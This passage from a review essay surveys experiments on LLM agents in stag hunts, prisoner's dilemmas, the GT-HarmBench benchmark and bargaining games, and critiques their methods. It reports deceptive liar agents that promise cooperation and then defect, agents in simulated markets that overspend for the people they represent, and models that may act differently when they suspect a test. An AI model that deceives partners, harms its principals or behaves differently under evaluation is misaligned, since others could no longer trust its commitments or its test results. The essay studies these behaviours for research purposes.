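An agent that follows the threshold and is 70% sure its partner will hunt stag should hunt stag in the first version and hare in the second. Affonso doesn't report the two versions separately, so the paper doesn't show whether the models did this. It combines six games into one coordination rate for each model, and these rates range from 62% to 85%. The rate counts every round in which both players made the same choice, so two agents that both hunt hare count as coordinated. One of the six games is matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching.

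The trial counts are also inconsistent. Affonso says the first group of models alone produced 54,560 trials, but the whole dataset has 51,906.

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) describes a harder stag hunt. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, played for 20 rounds. Hunting stag scored 20 if all ten did it and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always scored 12. To justify hunting stag, a player therefore needs a 60% chance that all nine others will join, or 94% confidence in each of them if they decide independently. The students in the minimum-effort experiments needed about the same confidence in each other, and cooperation in their groups collapsed.

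Ilami and Heydari ran a stag hunt 180 times among copies of the same model, varying how much each agent could see of the others' past choices. They report that the groups settled on stag under essentially any arrangement.

The agents may still have taken the threshold into account. Copies of one model tend to choose alike, and if they always did, each would need only a 60% chance that the rest would hunt stag, rather than 94% confidence in each one. An agent that confidently expected the others to hunt stag would also be right to join them. The game used only one model and one set of payoffs, so it can't show at what point the copies would have switched to hare.

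### Do agents follow the threshold?

The most direct test is *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026). It used seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.1 8B, in groups of two, three or five copies that played for up to four rounds. The agents took turns announcing "stag" or "hare" with a one-sentence reason. Each stag hunter scored 4 if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, while an agent that chose hare scored 2.

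The threshold depended on how many hunters the stag required. In a group of five where three were enough, an agent needed to believe that each of the others was at least 39% likely to hunt stag. If all five were needed, the threshold rose to 84%.

Liu and colleagues compared 2,852 choices with three simple rules. Each rule estimates the other players' likely behaviour from their announcements and calls for hunting stag only if the estimate is above the threshold. The rules matched 83% to 85% of the choices overall, but the match was weakest for Llama 3.1 8B, at about 62%.

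Those rates could be misleading, because an agent that always hunted stag would also match a rule whenever the rule recommended stag. A more convincing result is that six of the seven models generally became more likely to hunt stag as the estimate rose past the threshold. So most of the models responded to evidence about the others in roughly the right way, although this doesn't show that they calculated anything. The prompt also encouraged this behaviour by telling the agents to help the group reach the best equilibrium and to consider whether they trusted the others.

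### One-word messages

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four agents play a stag hunt that required all four to cooperate. In some groups, each agent could first send the others a non-binding, one-word message. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

| Group | No messages | One-word messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
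| Two pairs, each from one model family | 52.2% | 100% |

The four models were Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. A later paper on the same game gives the payoffs as 10 for a successful stag hunt, 3 for a hare and 0 for a failed stag hunt. For hunting stag to be worthwhile, an agent therefore needs to be about 67% confident that each of the other three will join, as in the earlier example with four hunters.

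Both results for the mixed groups fit that threshold if the messages changed what the agents expected, much as written notes did for Charness's players in Barcelona. Agents from the same family did better without messages, which suggests that similar models anticipate each other more easily. Madmoun and Lahlou call this experiment a pilot, but report the same pattern with two other models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

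Messages were less useful when agents were tempted to break their word. Madmoun and Lahlou also ran a ten-round game in which four agents contributed tokens to a shared pot and could pay to punish each other. When the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128. Some agents exploited those that signalled cooperation, and punishments reduced the gains further. When the multiplier was 4, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and the average payoff from 458 to 480. If four players share the pot equally, a multiplier of 4 gives contributors back every token they put in, so they lose nothing by contributing.

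Some agents played the same game after a series of others that included short prisoner's dilemmas, and were given strategic lessons that another model had written from the results. They averaged 154 points, compared with 212 for agents with no earlier games and 251 for agents whose "lessons" were bland remarks such as "Consider your options carefully". One agent cited the lessons as a reason to defect from the first round. The agents that learned to expect defection helped bring it about, which resembles the danger of telling everyone in a stag hunt to expect the others to hunt rabbit.

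### False promises

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) made one of the four players in the hunt a liar who always announced "stag" and then hunted hare. This made a successful hunt impossible, so the experiment in effect measured how quickly the other three gave up. They ran 20 trials of five rounds in each condition. The table gives the share of honest agents that hunted stag.

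| Round | No liar | One liar | Two liars | One liar who hunts hare half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 91% | 43% | 23% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 38% | 33% | 48% |

Most agents believed the first promise, and many stopped believing promises after being betrayed. But in groups where one agent always lied, 38% were still hunting stag in the fifth round, after four failed hunts. Honest agents in those groups averaged 1.5 points per round, half of what they would have scored by hunting hare.

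In the last column, success was still possible. Hunting stag was worthwhile for an honest agent if there was at least a 30% chance that the other three would all hunt stag too. If the liar hunted stag half the time, the other two honest agents each had to be at least 77% likely to do so. They were in the first round, but not by the second. Many honest agents kept hunting stag anyway, and honest agents averaged only 2.37 points over the five rounds, again less than a hare was worth.

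Against the constant liar, Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good, while Qwen and Llama mostly kept trying for stag. The switchers averaged 2.42 points per round and the others 0.45.

El Mir and colleagues describe these as two stable types of agent, but GPT-4o doesn't fit that description. It switched permanently to hare in all 27 trials in groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five or six. The 20 trials per condition may also be less informative than they seem, because the researchers set the models' randomness ("temperature") to zero, which makes their answers more repetitive.

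Honest agents also stopped cooperating when they knew that they couldn't see every message. The table shows how often all four hunted stag.

| Messages visible to an agent | Agents told who sees what | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central agent's, who sees all | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation fell because the agents knew messages were missing, not because they lacked the information in them. That is plausible, but the prompts in the last column also left out the number of players, so an agent that saw two promises could assume it had heard from everyone. Even when all messages were visible, the shorter prompt raised cooperation from 70% to 100%, so some of the difference came from the wording.

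Liu and colleagues studied false reports by using a program that secretly reversed some agents' choices. If an agent chose stag, the program reported and scored its choice as hare. In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the success rate fell from 97% when one agent was affected to 12% when four were. Under the agents' original choices, it would have fallen from 97% to 78%. Most of the drop therefore came from the reversals themselves rather than a loss of trust.

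The agents arguably trusted too much. In one of the paper's analyses, honest agents averaged 1.44 points when 80% of the group was affected, although hunting hare always earned 2. Agents in an AI agreement would be easy to exploit if they kept cooperating after unexplained failures, but stopping after one failure might end a good agreement because of a technical fault.

### GT-HarmBench

The experiments above describe hunts or abstract options, whereas *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,535 stories about AI risks, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each story has the structure of one of six simple games. A model reads the story from each side's point of view and recommends a choice to that side, without seeing numerical payoffs.

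The score is the share of stories in which the two recommendations produce the highest total payoff. Fifteen models averaged 61%:

| Game | Stories | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| Pub game | 141 | 47% | 23% | 68% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Pure coordination | 180 | 80% | 50% | 92% |
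| No conflict | 28 | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest score in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the pub game, but Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen3 8B scored higher than it in the stag hunt. GPT-5.2 scored 59% in the prisoner's dilemma but only 31% in the stag hunt, where a player gains nothing by defecting if the other cooperates. Whether a model cooperates when defecting would pay more is therefore a poor guide to whether it cooperates when the only risk is that the other player won't.

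The benchmark counts every recommendation to hunt hare as a failure. But in a stag hunt with a threshold of 90%, hare can be the sensible choice for a player who knows little about the other side. Cobben and colleagues don't report results by threshold, so a low score could reflect either poor reasoning or reasonable caution.

The stories are also open to doubt because GPT-5.1 wrote them, judged whether they were good enough to include, and was one of the models tested. It rejected about a third of its own stag hunts but only 2% of its prisoner's dilemmas. Two people classified 30 of the stories by game and agreed on 26, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

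### Pub games and focal points

In the pub game, the models chose the same option 47% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two people tossing coins. People matched at similar rates, 46% and 47%, in the experiments by Crawford and colleagues where they disagreed about which prize they preferred, though the stories were very different from those games.

The models did better when neither side preferred a particular option. In these pure coordination stories, with payoffs added, they matched 85% of the time. They often chose whichever option was listed first. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order, the match rate fell by 10.5 points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. So the models were using the content of the stories as well as the order. Two companies' agents may not receive their options in the same order, so a focal point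 that depends on order could disappear outside the laboratory.

In the main results, each model plays against a copy of itself. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the average score across all the games was 6 points lower, and the most cooperative models' scores fell the most. The higher score from matching models may still be relevant to real negotiations if both governments consult the same model.

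There is less evidence about how models play with people. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 played the repeated pub game poorly because it did not adopt the simple convention of taking turns. It coordinated better with human partners when the researchers first asked it to predict the other player's move. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better with people.

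Cobben and colleagues also added institutions to the stories for six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a choice to each side raised the average score from 62% to 93%, which recalls the people who all followed the suggestion of Schelling's mediator. Contracts raised it by only 3 points. In chicken, contracts raised the share of stories that ended in a crash from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. Models told that the other side would swerve often went straight ahead. These institutions were only extra sentences in a prompt, and a trusted mediator's recommendation may come close to telling the model the answer.

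### Offers, demands and refusals

There is less evidence on bargaining. In Affonso's ultimatum game, one agent offered another part of 100 tokens. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%, at or slightly above the human average of about 40%. OpenAI's newest models offered less. Affonso recorded how often responders rejected offers but did not report the rates, so the paper doesn't show whether the models would reject an offer of 20 tokens, as about half of people do.

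In a second game, two agents each demanded a share of 100 tokens, and both got nothing if their demands totaled more than 100. Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41%. Two such agents would stay within the limit but leave 18 to 36 tokens unclaimed. The people who bargained on a shared screen tried to avoid this kind of waste, but unlike the agents, they could respond to each other's claims.

Models that make cautious demands don't always behave generously. When the cheaper models played each other, their average demands were between 32% and 51%, regardless of how willing they were to cooperate in other games. An owner therefore couldn't choose a good negotiator based on how a model plays the prisoner's dilemma.

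Experiments in simulated markets suggest that agents sometimes accept bad terms. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues found that agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so a fast reply gave 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had agents negotiate the sale of consumer products for buyers and sellers, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. These agents harmed the people they represented by agreeing too easily. Neither result concerns terms that endanger outsiders, which matter more for an AI agreement.

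An important gap in the research is how an agent responds when its offer is refused. It might retaliate, repeat its demand or make a better offer. Affonso's agents played a game of alternating offers that could have shown this, but the paper doesn't report what happened after a rejection.

The closest evidence is how the models responded to defection in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games:

| Model | Cooperated after the other cooperated | Cooperated after the other defected |
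|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The first three almost always answered defection with defection. That is reasonable after a broken promise, but would be a bad response to an honest refusal. The games had no option to decline, so they didn't test whether the models would distinguish the two. The tit-for-tat agents trained by Stastny and colleagues sometimes mistook a disagreement about fairness for defection.

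### From prompts to real negotiations

Many of these games are described in models' training data. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters, but the main prisoner's dilemma still used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which appear in many textbooks. A model that recognises them may repeat the textbook answer instead of working out what to do.

Cobben and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose the textbook equilibrium 91% of the time. When they kept the stories and added payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the average score fell by 10.6 points. The payoffs may have led the models to apply game theory, or may just have made self-interest more prominent. Either way, a model can look cooperative or selfish depending on how a researcher describes the same incentives.

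A deployed agent would usually have instructions from an owner. Liu and colleagues told their agents to help the group, while Affonso gave no general instructions beyond the game. A company might tell its agent to get the best possible price, and none of the results above shows how much of the cooperation would remain. Cobben and colleagues' models only gave advice, so their results are even weaker evidence of how an agent that can sign a contract or move money would behave.

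People become less willing to reject low offers when they could lose many hours' pay, but a model has nothing to lose, whether the prompt mentions ten points or a war. A model might also behave differently if it suspects a test. Cobben and colleagues found signs of such suspicion in only 0.34% of cases when they checked the written reasoning of ten models, though a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

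Finally, results for one model may not apply to its successor. Among models that Affonso tested in the same way, cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that upgraded the model behind its negotiating agent would have to test the agent again.
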